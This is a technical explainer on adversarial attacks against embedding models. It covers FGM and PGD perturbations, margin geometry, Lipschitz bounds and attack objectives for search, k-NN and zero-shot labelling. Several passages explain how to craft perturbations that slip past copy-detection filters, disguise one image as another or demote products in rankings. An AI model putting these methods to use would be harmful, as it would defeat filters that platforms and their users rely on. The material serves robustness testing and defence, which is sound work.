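# Adversarial perturbations on embedding models: running FGM and PGD attacks, measuring changed decisions, and what the rates mean for similarity search

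## Embeddings, nearest-neighbour decisions and bounded perturbations

An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred to a few thousand, that represents an image, a sentence or some other item. The neural network that computes it, called an encoder or embedding model, is a function f that takes an input x and returns a vector f(x). Training places similar items close together, so two photographs of the same dog should get nearly the same vector and a photograph of a lorry a very different one. Search engines, classifiers and clustering programs can then work from the vectors alone. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to move the vector much further than a change that small should. If the vector moves far enough, the search returns a different item or the classifier a different label, though a person comparing the two inputs may notice no difference.

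Much of the recent work concerns CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to place a picture and a matching caption near each other in the same space. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. Amazon's Titan is a commercial embedding model that customers can query but not inspect.

### From vectors to decisions

Most systems measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

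cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product and ‖u‖ the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance ‖u − v‖, also depends on how long the vectors are, so in general the two measures can pick different nearest neighbours. Many systems first rescale every vector to length one, however, and then each measure determines the other:

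‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For unit vectors, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same nearest neighbour. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45.

Systems turn these comparisons into decisions in several ways.

- Top-k search compares the query's vector with the stored vectors and returns the k most similar items. The first of them is the nearest neighbour.
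- k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) labelling needs stored items that carry labels. The query takes the label that is most common among its k nearest neighbours.
- Zero-shot labelling needs no labelled images. As *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes it for CLIP, a template turns each class name into a short text prompt, the text encoder turns the prompt into a vector, and the image gets the class whose prompt matches best.
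- A same-or-different test declares two items a match if their similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. Face verification and duplicate detection work like this.
- Cluster assignment, in its simplest form, puts an item in the group whose centre is nearest.

In most of these cases, the decision changes when the perturbation eliminates the margin, which is the top candidate's lead over the next-best one. The threshold test instead compares a score with a fixed value, so the decision changes when the score crosses that value.

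A perturbation can change a search result without making it worse. If a collection holds two near-identical photographs of the same dog, a small perturbation may swap first and second place, and no user would care. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) embed altered query images with OpenCLIP and Titan. They record a failure only when the system retrieves an image from a different category, which excludes such swaps.

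### What counts as a small change

The perturbed input is x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the change the attacker makes. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) gives the usual rule, which is that an attacker who has seen both the model and the input may add any δ whose size in a stated norm is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. Nearly all the work on images uses the L-infinity or L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so an L-infinity budget lets every pixel change a little. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker can spread an L2 budget across many pixels or concentrate it in a few.

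An 8-bit RGB image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Software usually divides these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets an attack raise or lower every number in the image at once, each by at most four steps. A red value of 120, for example, can become any value from 116 to 124. The result must also be a valid image, so attack programs clip values that fall outside the allowed range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. A value of 254 can therefore rise by only one step.

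A perturbation budget such as 4/255 is meaningless unless its norm is specified. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows every one of them to change by that amount, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 6.1. Changing just one value by 4/255 would use up an L2 budget of 4/255.

The relative size of a perturbation budget also depends on the pixel scale. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses budgets of 10 for L-infinity and 2,000 for L2, with pixels on the 0 to 255 scale. An average image on that scale has norms of roughly 250 and 50,000, so each budget is about 4% of the corresponding norm.

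Some perturbation budgets in the literature are large. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, attack CLIP-type encoders at 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255. At 64/255, each pixel value can change by up to a quarter of its full range, which is likely to be noticeable.

### How the attacks developed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would make an image classifier output a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they tried. One of their targets resembled an embedding system, because it detected cars using features that a network had learned without labels from about ten million YouTube images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow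 search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds ε to each pixel value or subtracts it, whichever raises the model's loss (its measure of error). Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, targeted an internal representation instead of a label. They altered a source image, by no more than 10 steps out of 255 per value, until its representation matched that of an unrelated "guide" image, and the altered image often became the guide's nearest neighbour. Attacks on similarity search descend more from this experiment than from the attacks on classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as a constrained maximisation problem and made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the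 perturbation back within the allowed budget after each one.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain why four steps out of 255 can be enough to change a model's output. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε·m·n. The L-infinity size of the change is still ε, however large n is. With 150,528 inputs and ε = 4/255, the sum shifts by about 2,360 times the average weight magnitude. The argument does not require the output to be a class label, so it also applies to the coordinates of an embedding. However, it is exact only for linear models, and Mądry and colleagues later found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, which would not be possible if the model were purely linear.

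Random noise has no such effect, because random changes mostly cancel out. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. A test with noise, fog or rain therefore cannot replace a gradient attack, though it is useful for measuring how a model handles conditions that a camera will actually meet.

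### Where the change enters, and who can make it

Changing the input requires the least access, because anyone who can submit a picture to a search system can submit an altered one. The standard test lets the attacker set every pixel, but NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* points out that real attackers rarely have that much control. They may control only a sticker on an object or a banner advertisement inside a screenshot.

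Text is harder to perturb than an image because 4/255 can't be added to a word. A text encoder first looks up a vector for each word or word fragment, and a tester can perturb those vectors with the same gradient methods that work on pixels. But the perturbed vector generally lies between words, and no sentence that a user could type produces it. Only someone who runs the network and can change its internal values can make this perturbation, so we learn how sensitive the encoder is but rather little about what a hostile user could do. Internal vectors also lack a natural unit for the budget ε, which is meaningful only relative to the typical size of the vector. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers during training, networks with unbounded activations made those activations very large, which left the perturbation tiny by comparison.

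Someone with write access to the database can alter a stored vector directly. The defence is to restrict that access, since the change bypasses the encoder and a more robust encoder would not prevent it.

The effect of an attack through the input depends on which side of the comparison the attacker perturbs. A query-side attacker perturbs the item used to search, such as an upload that a filter would otherwise match against known forbidden images, and affects only that search. An index-side attacker perturbs an item that will be added to the collection, such as a product photograph, hoping it will appear in other people's results. This attacker usually doesn't know the queries.

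Attackers also differ in what they know about the target encoder. A white-box attack uses the encoder's own gradients. A query-based attack sends inputs to a closed model and estimates gradients from its outputs. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on another encoder and tries it on the target. Keeping a model closed offers little protection. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) reports misleading tasks built on the closed Titan model as well as on the open OpenCLIP. The paper also stresses that moving one embedding can mislead several later tasks at once, including ones the attacker doesn't know about, because they all use the same vector.

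An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong neighbour or label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. Targeted attacks transfer less well to other networks. When Sabour and colleagues attacked one network directly, it gave the altered image the guide image's class in 95% of 100 random pairs. Other networks misclassified such images 54% of the time on average, but usually not consistently as the guide's class.

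A high score on the attacked encoder can therefore be misleading. Yang and Zhou checked their altered images with a separately trained classifier. A 100-step PGD attack raised the attacked encoder's similarity to the target text to as much as 0.63, against 0.49 for their standard attack, but the separate classifier showed no more evidence of the target than before. This matters a great deal for a claim that models in general would match the image to the target, but hardly at all for an attack on one known search system, where that system's own encoder determines the result.

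### An unsettled name for the result

"Classification-change rate" has no fixed definition in the literature. From here on, it means the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after the perturbation, whether or not the first label was right. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this quantity the fooling ratio. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) calls it the fooling rate and treats it as the attack's percentage of success, while *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying ciphers, uses the term "flip rate". "Attack success rate" can mean the same quantity, the share of correctly classified inputs that become misclassified, or the share that reach a chosen target label. For search, where there may be no labels, the counterpart is the neighbour-change rate, the share of queries whose top-ranked item changes after the perturbation.

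Researchers disagree about what an adversarial example is. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) identifies three common definitions, two of which are practical to measure. Under the first, the prediction changes. Under the second, the prediction on the perturbed input differs from the original's true label. Suppose a system labels a photograph of a husky "wolf" before an attack. If the label is still "wolf" afterward, the second definition counts it as an adversarial example even though the prediction hasn't changed. If the attack changes the label to "husky", the first definition counts it even though the prediction is now correct. Javanmard and Mehrabi's boundary risk excludes both cases by counting only inputs that were classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

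Ranking classifiers by flip rate instead of accuracy can reverse their order. In *ACTS*, a rule based only on file size had a flip rate of 0% under every change that kept the size fixed. A random forest, which was far more accurate, changed 76.1% of its predictions when the testers added sixteen zero bytes to the start of each file.

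## How far an embedding must move before the decision changes

Take two stored vectors of length one: a, the query's current nearest neighbour, and b, a rival. The query vector z also has length one, so its cosine similarity with each of them is a dot product, and the margin is

m = z · (a − b)

The search returns b instead of a when m falls below zero. If z moves by a displacement v, the margin changes by v · (a − b). Moving directly against a − b reduces it fastest, by ‖a − b‖ for each unit of movement, so the shortest displacement that reaches the switch has length

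distance = z · (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

The points equally close to a and b form a plane halfway between them, and the formula gives the perpendicular distance from z to that plane. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form for Euclidean search over stored vectors of any length, (‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖). It reduces to the formula above when a and b have length one.

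Suppose the three vectors lie in a flat plane, with z at 0 degrees, a at 20 and b at −30. The cosines are 0.940 for a and 0.866 for b, so the margin is 0.074. Dividing the margin by the length of a − b, which is 0.845, gives a distance to the switch of 0.087. That corresponds to a turn of 5 degrees, because a and b tie at −5 degrees, halfway between them.

After that turn, the query still has a cosine of 0.996 with its original position, but the slightest further turn makes the search return a different item. A turn of 20 degrees the other way lowers the cosine to 0.940 and leaves item a in first place. Similarity between the clean and perturbed vectors therefore does not show whether the result has changed or is close to changing. This fits the finding by De Silva and colleagues that the size of the displacement did not predict retrieval failure.

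The raw margin can mislead too. If we add a third stored vector, c, at 24 degrees, its cosine with z is 0.914, so it ranks second, only 0.026 behind a. But a and c are so close together that almost any movement of z raises or lowers both similarities at once, and z must move at least 0.375 before c overtakes a. It has to move less than a quarter as far for b, the third-ranked item, to overtake a.

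### From the input to the vector

An attacker usually changes the input x and can move z only through the encoder. For a small change δ, the new vector is approximately

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of the encoder's local slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the embedding changes with one input value. An encoder with 768 outputs and 150,528 pixel values has a Jacobian with about 116 million entries. Its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it stretches any input change. If that value is 2, a change with an L2 norm of 0.01 moves the vector by at most about 0.02.

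The input change that moves the vector furthest may not move it towards the rival. To first order, an input change δ changes the margin by (a − b) · Jδ, so an L2 budget of ε can reduce the margin by at most ε‖Jᵀ(a − b)‖. The vector Jᵀ(a − b) is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, and it can be computed in one backward pass without building J. Dividing the margin by the length of this gradient gives an estimate of the budget needed for a switch. The estimate is inexact because the gradient changes as the input moves.

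A guarantee requires a limit on the stretch that holds everywhere. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the usual one. A function f has a global Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

A perturbation of L2 size ε then moves the vector by at most Lε, so it cannot change the decision while ε is below distance / L. With the example's distance of 0.087 and L = 10, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.0087 can change the decision.

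That is much smaller than the perturbations typically used in image attacks. On a 224 by 224 image, a 4/255 L-infinity budget allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 6.1. To guarantee that no perturbation of that size changes the decision, the encoder's Lipschitz constant L would have to be below about 0.014. An encoder with such a small constant could still tell images apart, since an all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart in L2 norm, but it is hard to prove that a useful encoder has one.

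### Why the guarantees are usually loose

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. The true value can be far lower. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal movement by 3 and shrinks vertical movement to a third, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The product equals the true constant only when the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most.

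Overestimates for single operations get multiplied as well. Luo and colleagues found that earlier work had used a constant of 1 for softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that sum to one. The exact value is 1/2.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention, which transformers use to combine information from different image patches or words, has no global Lipschitz constant. Its slopes can grow with the spread of its input vectors, and a global constant would have to cover any spread. In a working encoder, however, pixel values have a fixed range and normalisation layers restrict the size of internal vectors, so a finite constant may still hold for the inputs that can occur.

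That is one reason to work with local constants. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) defines the local Lipschitz constant as the largest singular value of the Jacobian over a chosen region. Guaranteeing a search result requires a region that contains every input within the budget, so measuring the Jacobian only at the clean image is not enough.

Local bounds can be loose too. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives a worst-case bound for one attention layer that grows with the square root of n, the number of tokens (patches or word fragments) the layer processes. Specially constructed inputs reached that growth rate, but on real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, the measured constant grew only like n^(1/4). For 256 tokens, the two rates give 16 and 4, ignoring constant factors. A fourfold overestimate in each of twelve layers would multiply the final bound by nearly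 17 million. Randomised smoothing avoids this multiplication by averaging the outputs for many noisy copies of an input.

Even an exact L would be pessimistic for most queries, because using it assumes that the vector always moves straight toward the nearest rival.

### Random and chosen directions

In 768 dimensions, a random displacement rarely points toward the rival. Its squared length is the sum of its squared components along 768 perpendicular axes, and if all directions are equally likely, each axis accounts for 1/768 of that sum on average. The typical component along any one direction, including the one toward the rival, is therefore 1/√768 of the length, or about 1/28.

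In the example, a displacement of 0.087 in the chosen direction reaches the point where b overtakes a, with the cosine to the clean vector still at 0.996. A random displacement of the same length typically moves z by only about 0.003 along that direction, and half the time it moves z the wrong way. Even a random displacement of 0.5, which lowers the cosine to about 0.89, would put b ahead of a less than once in a million tries.

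Noise added to pixels does not spread evenly across the embedding, however, because the encoder stretches some directions much more than others. The displacement may fall mostly within a few dimensions. If it were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, and the direction towards the rival lay within those 50, the typical component in that direction would be about 1/7 of the displacement's length. The figure of 1/28 is therefore only a guide to scale, and a particular encoder may respond to noise differently.

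The same square root applies to perturbations of the input. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that for a linear classifier with d input values, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label. For 150,528 values, that factor is about 388. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if their decision boundaries curve gently enough, and the estimates closely matched measurements on deep image networks. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) obtains the same scaling for linear classifiers under uniform and Gaussian noise, provided the classifier's weight vector is random.

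An attacker needs surprisingly little control to overcome most of this handicap. Fawzi and colleagues find that if the attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, it has to be only about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. With 1% of the dimensions, that factor is ten. The changes made by a sticker or a banner advertisement are not confined to a random subspace, so the formula is at best a rough guide to such attacks, but it suggests that controlling a small part of the input can be enough.

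### Many rivals and their cells

In a real collection, every stored vector other than a has its own plane. Together these planes enclose the Voronoi cell of a, the region where a is the nearest neighbour. The shortest way out of the cell is through the nearest plane, so the smallest move that changes the top result is the minimum of the distance formula over all the other vectors. A tester can compute it exactly in one pass over the collection. Checking only the second-ranked item is not enough, as the example with c shows. Adding an item adds a plane, so unless the new item becomes the nearest neighbour itself, it can only shrink the cell or leave it unchanged.

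Finding the shortest route to a different label takes more work, because the neighbouring cells may carry the same label as a. For each stored item with a different label, Wang, Liu and colleagues compute the smallest displacement that brings the query closer to that item than to every item with the original label. Each computation is a convex quadratic programme, which software can solve exactly in polynomial time. The length of the shortest of these displacements is the exact distance to a different label. On the MNIST handwritten digits there were about 54,000 such problems per query, but quick lower bounds ruled out all but 2.5 of them on average.

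A weak attack can make a system look more robust than it is. Over 100 MNIST digits, the exact mean distance to a label change was 1.49. A simple attack that moved each digit straight towards a nearby item of another class gave a mean of 1.85, which overstates the robustness by 24%. Any successful attack gives only an upper bound on the shortest distance, and a verification method gives a lower bound.

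These tests compared raw pixels, without an encoder. At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the error of nearest-neighbour labelling on MNIST rose from 3.4% to 27.1%, while that of a small convolutional network rose from 1.1% to 81.7%. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) also attacked nearest-neighbour labelling of raw MNIST pixels, and the altered digits began to look like digits of the target class. Both results suggest that comparing neighbours is not especially fragile in itself, and that a learned encoder can add much of the fragility. The evidence is thin, though, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the errors under attack were nearly equal, at 78.3% for nearest neighbours and 81.9% for the network.

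### Votes among k neighbours

A k-NN label depends on which k items are nearest, so each region of the embedding space corresponds to a set of k items. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes this standard geometry, in which each region is convex and bounded by up to k(n − k) planes, where n is the number of stored items. With 10,000 items and k = 5, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets, far too many to check.

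Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, search outwards from the query instead. Their algorithm, GeoAdEx, lists the faces of the query's Voronoi region in order of distance. It takes the nearest face off the list, adds the faces of the region on the other side, and repeats until the nearest remaining face leads to a region with a different majority label. With no time limit, it finds the exact distance to the nearest label change. If the tester stops it early, the distance to the last face taken off the list is a lower bound, and any label change already found gives an upper bound.

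For larger collections, an approximate version considers only the stored items closest to each current neighbour, which saves time but can miss a face. In most experiments with k = 3, 5 and 7, Sitawarin and colleagues' search found shorter adversarial distances than every rival attack, with means up to 25% below the next best, but it took longer to run.

A larger k forces an attacker to displace more neighbours, but this may not make the vote safer. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this on two MNIST digits. When k rose from 1 to 9, the mean perturbation their best attack needed rose from 2.49 to 3.79, but their lower bound fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.18. The true distance at k = 9 could be anywhere between 2.18 and 3.79, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real robustness and how much comes from the attack performing worse on a harder problem.

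Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, study the robustness radius, the distance from an input to the closest input with a different predicted label. They prove that for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier with fixed k, this radius shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, wherever the true label is uncertain, because more data fills those areas with closely packed items of both labels. Their proof that the classifier can approach the robustness of the best possible classifier requires k to grow at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the dimension of the vectors and n is the number of training items. For a million vectors of 768 dimensions, that is roughly 100,000 neighbours, ignoring constant factors. They consider such values impractical and propose deleting stored items that lie too close to items with another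 label.

### Pairs and learned metrics

Huai, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Metric Learning*, define robustness for same-or-different tests, where the attacker may alter both items. A learned metric D, the distance between two items after the encoder has processed them, counts a pair as similar if D(x₁, x₂) is at most a threshold γ. The pairwise robustness of a similar pair is the smallest total change to both inputs that separates them:

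minimise ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ subject to D(x₁ + δ₁, x₂ + δ₂) > γ

With a linear encoder, an attacker who can alter both items needs as much total change as one who can alter only one, because only the difference δ₁ − δ₂ affects the distance. Altering both helps when each item has its own budget, because each then needs only half the change. With a nonlinear encoder, the attacker can also put more of the change into whichever item's changes the encoder amplifies more.

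Many encoders learn from a loss that requires a gap between the distances of matching and non-matching pairs. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) points out that a metric with such a gap can still be sensitive to small changes in the input. For example, multiplying every embedding by ten makes every Euclidean gap ten times as wide, but each input change also moves the embedding ten times as far, so the same perturbations still succeed. The paper proposes enlarging each training item's certified neighbourhood, the largest sphere within which the item can move without changing the label of its nearest neighbour.

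Exact tools are most developed for linear encoders. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) introduced robustness verification and a certified defence for k-NN with a Mahalanobis distance, which is Euclidean distance after a linear transformation. It left nonlinear metrics to future work. Huai and colleagues later derived an upper bound on the loss that any attack on a pair can cause, and trained metrics to keep that bound low.

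## Choosing what the attack should maximise when there is no class label

An attack on a classifier raises the loss on a label. An encoder returns only a vector, so the tester must first write an objective, a function that turns the vector into a single number for the attack to raise or lower. If L is the objective and z = f(x + δ) is the perturbed embedding, the gradient with respect to the input is

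∇_δ L = Jᵀ ∇_z L

where J is the encoder's Jacobian at x + δ. The objective sets ∇_z L, a direction in the embedding space, and the backward pass converts that direction into a change of pixels. Two testers with the same encoder, budget and number of steps can therefore report very different change rates if they send the vector in different directions.

### Pushing the vector away from where it started

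The simplest objective needs only the encoder and the input:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Maximising the distance between the original and perturbed embeddings measures how far the embedding can move within the budget. This objective suits an encoder whose later use is unknown. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) use it in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* to generate training examples for a defence, reasoning that any attack on a ranking has to move a vector a long way.

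However, the objective does not depend on the stored items. In the earlier example, the query z is at 0 degrees, its nearest neighbour a is at 20 and the rival b is at −30. Turning z towards a scores the same as turning it equally far towards b, but only the turn towards b can change the search result.

The push-away attack can also overstate the robustness of an encoder trained to resist it. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained an MNIST encoder on push-away examples and measured recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour has the right class. Recall@1 stayed at 78.4% under the push-away attack but fell to 31.6% when they pulled each query towards the closest item of a wrong class. On the undefended encoder, the push-away attack was stronger, leaving recall@1 at 0.6%, compared with 10.5% under the pull attack, so both are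 worth running.

### The zero gradient at the clean input

The gradient of the push-away objective is

∇_δ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² = 2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x))

At δ = 0 the difference in brackets is zero, so the gradient is zero for every encoder, even a fragile one. Cosine similarity has the same problem, because similarity to the clean vector is highest at the clean input and a smooth function has zero gradient at its maximum. The unsquared distance has a kink at that point, so software may return either zero or an invalid number as the gradient.

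FGM takes its only step from the clean input, where the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack returns the image unchanged. The measured change rate is then 0% at every perturbation budget, which is easy to mistake for perfect robustness. PGD gets stuck in the same way if it starts from the clean input.

A less obvious version of this failure occurs when rounding errors, or randomness inside the network, leave a tiny difference between two embeddings of the same image. The sign function then scales a meaningless gradient up to the full budget, and the tester measures the effect of something close to random noise. The tester can detect both problems by printing the length of the gradient at the first step.

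One remedy is a random start, which shifts the input by a small random offset δ₀ before computing the gradient. The gradient at the shifted input is about 2JᵀJδ₀. Suppose a toy encoder multiplies its first input value by 10 and leaves its second unchanged. At an offset of (0.01, 0.01), the gradient is (2, 0.02), which points almost entirely along the first value, where the encoder stretches the input more. With FGM, the tester can compute the gradient at the shifted input but take the full step from the clean input, so the offset uses none of the budget.

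A tester can also directly compute the input direction that the encoder stretches most, which is v₁, the top right singular vector of J. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by JᵀJ and rescaling it to length one normally brings it to v₁. Each repetition needs one forward and one backward derivative calculation, without building J. To first order, δ = εv₁ and δ = −εv₁ both move the embedding as far as an L2 budget of ε allows, but in opposite directions, so the tester should try both. With an L-infinity budget, ε·sign(v₁) is a reasonable guess but not necessarily the best choice.

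The third remedy is an objective that compares the perturbed vector with something other than the clean vector, such as a target or a rival.

### Pulling the vector towards a target

A target attack chooses a vector t and solves

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − t‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Sabour and colleagues used this objective with t set to the representation of their guide image. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) states it for any layer of a network, with an L-infinity limit on each pixel. Tolias and colleagues proposed a version for image retrieval in 2019. Zhou and colleagues write that version as minimising 1 − f(x + δ)ᵀt for vectors of length one. Both versions test whether an attacker can make one item pass for another.

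The gradient at the clean input x is 2Jᵀ(f(x) − t), which is normally not zero, so a single step works. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses this gradient both in an iterative attack and in a single line search, which tries different step lengths along one direction. The target t can be the representation of a real image or any other vector.

The zero gradient can return when a filter checks for copies of known images. If the stored reference is the image the attacker wants to disguise, then t = f(x), and an attack that minimises similarity to t starts where the gradient is zero, so it needs a random start.

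*Mimic and Fool* (2019) uses feature matching to attack systems without knowing their task. The attack starts from a blank image or an unrelated fixed picture and alters it until its features match those of the original image. This shows that very different images can share features, but it does not test a small change to the original.

An attacker targeting a search system usually doesn't need an exact match. In the example, b ranks above a once z has turned 5 degrees, a sixth of the way to b. A tester should therefore check the search result after every step instead of waiting for the distance to fall to some low value.

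Getting closer to the target may not be enough to change the search result, either. If the target is item c at 24 degrees, turning z towards it also raises the similarity to a. The loss falls steadily, but a stays in first place until z passes 22 degrees.

### Making a rival outrank the current neighbour

A test of the top search result can minimise the margin itself:

m(δ) = cos(f(x + δ), a) − cos(f(x + δ), b)

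This objective rewards moving away from a as well as towards b, but the tester has to choose b, and the second-ranked item may be a poor choice, as c is in the example. The tester can rank several rivals using the previous section's estimate, the margin divided by the length of its input gradient, which takes one backward pass per rival. The tester can then target the most promising ones and count a success if any item replaces a.

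Zhou and colleagues extend this idea to whole rankings. An item's rank jumps in whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient. They replace it with a sum of hinge terms modelled on the triplet loss, which trains encoders to place a matching item closer to a query than a non-matching one. The term [u]₊ equals u when u is positive and zero otherwise. With d(q, c) as the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of q and c, the loss for raising a set C of chosen items by perturbing the query into q̃ is

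L_QA+ = Σ_{c∈C} Σ_{x∈X} [d(q̃, c) − d(q̃, x)]₊

where X is the collection. A term is positive only while some item x is closer to the query than c is. When C contains one item, the loss reaches zero once that item ties for first place or takes it outright. Exchanging the two distances gives L_QA−, the loss for lowering the chosen items.

For an index-side attack, the perturbed item is a stored item c̃ and the sum runs over a set Q of queries:

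L_CA+ = Σ_{q∈Q} Σ_{x∈X} [d(q, c̃) − d(q, x)]₊

Swapping the distances again gives L_CA−, the loss for lowering the item's rank. The distances d(q, x) do not depend on the perturbation, so the tester can compute them once. In a query-side attack, every distance changes at each step, so summing over a large collection takes a lot of computation.

These losses can be stricter than the test. L_QA− reaches zero only when each chosen item is at least as far from the query as every other item in the collection. If the test only checks whether item a loses first place, most of the loss terms are irrelevant, and restricting X to the closest competing items focuses the attack on the relevant ones.

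Perturbing a query can also fill the results with unrelated items, such as toasters in a search for lamps. To demote one product without the user noticing, Zhou and colleagues add a second loss that keeps the query's five most relevant other items near the top. This extra loss makes the attack harder, so a rate measured with it does not measure the encoder's worst case.

### Smoothing a vote among k neighbours

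A k-NN label has the same difficulty as a rank, because each stored item either votes or does not. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replace this switch with a gradual one:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ σ(‖f(xᵢ) − f(x + δ)‖ − η)

The sum runs over a few chosen stored items xᵢ. The weight wᵢ is 1 for items with the label the attacker wants and −1 for the others. The sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−αu)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply. The threshold η approximates the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, so an item inside that distance counts roughly as a voter. An attack with this objective tests whether enough neighbours can be changed to change the vote. The attacker needs the stored items and their labels to compute the objective.

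Sitawarin and Wagner tested the smoothed-vote attack on Deep k-NN, a defence that finds the 75 nearest neighbours at each of four network layers and combines their votes. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%, whereas pulling the image towards a single guide item reduced it only to 88.91%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of smoothing, because the guide attack matched only the first layer and used a different optimiser, while the smoothed attack covered all four layers. Even so, a tester who ran only the guide attack would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

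The smoothed vote's threshold and chosen items stay fixed as the input moves and gains different neighbours, which weakens the attack. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, update both during the attack and replace the sigmoid with a hinge. They also run the attack several times, starting from the clean input with added noise and from nearby items of a wrong class. They compared their attacks with an exact method for finding the shortest perturbation when labelling raw MNIST pixels with k = 1. Their first attack overestimated the mean shortest length by 39%, and the new one by 11%. *AdvKnn* (2019) instead uses a differentiable network block that approximates the distribution of the k nearest neighbours and supplies gradients to existing attacks.

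### Attacking through a label head

If a classifier uses the embeddings, the tester can attach it to the encoder and raise its cross-entropy loss:

maximise −log p_y, where p_y = exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c)

For a linear head, the score s_c is w_c · f(x + δ) plus a constant, where w_c is the learned weight vector for class c. For zero-shot labelling, s_c is cos(f(x + δ), t_c)/τ, where t_c is the embedding of the class's text prompt and τ is a fixed scale. To measure the classification-change rate, y should be the label predicted for the clean input. If y is the true label instead, the attack is not specifically directed at changing predictions that were already wrong.

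Cross-entropy has a usable gradient at the clean input unless the head is almost certain of its answer, when the gradient can become too small for the computer to represent accurately. Using the difference between the top two scores avoids this problem. For zero-shot labels, that difference is the search margin with text prompts in place of stored images.

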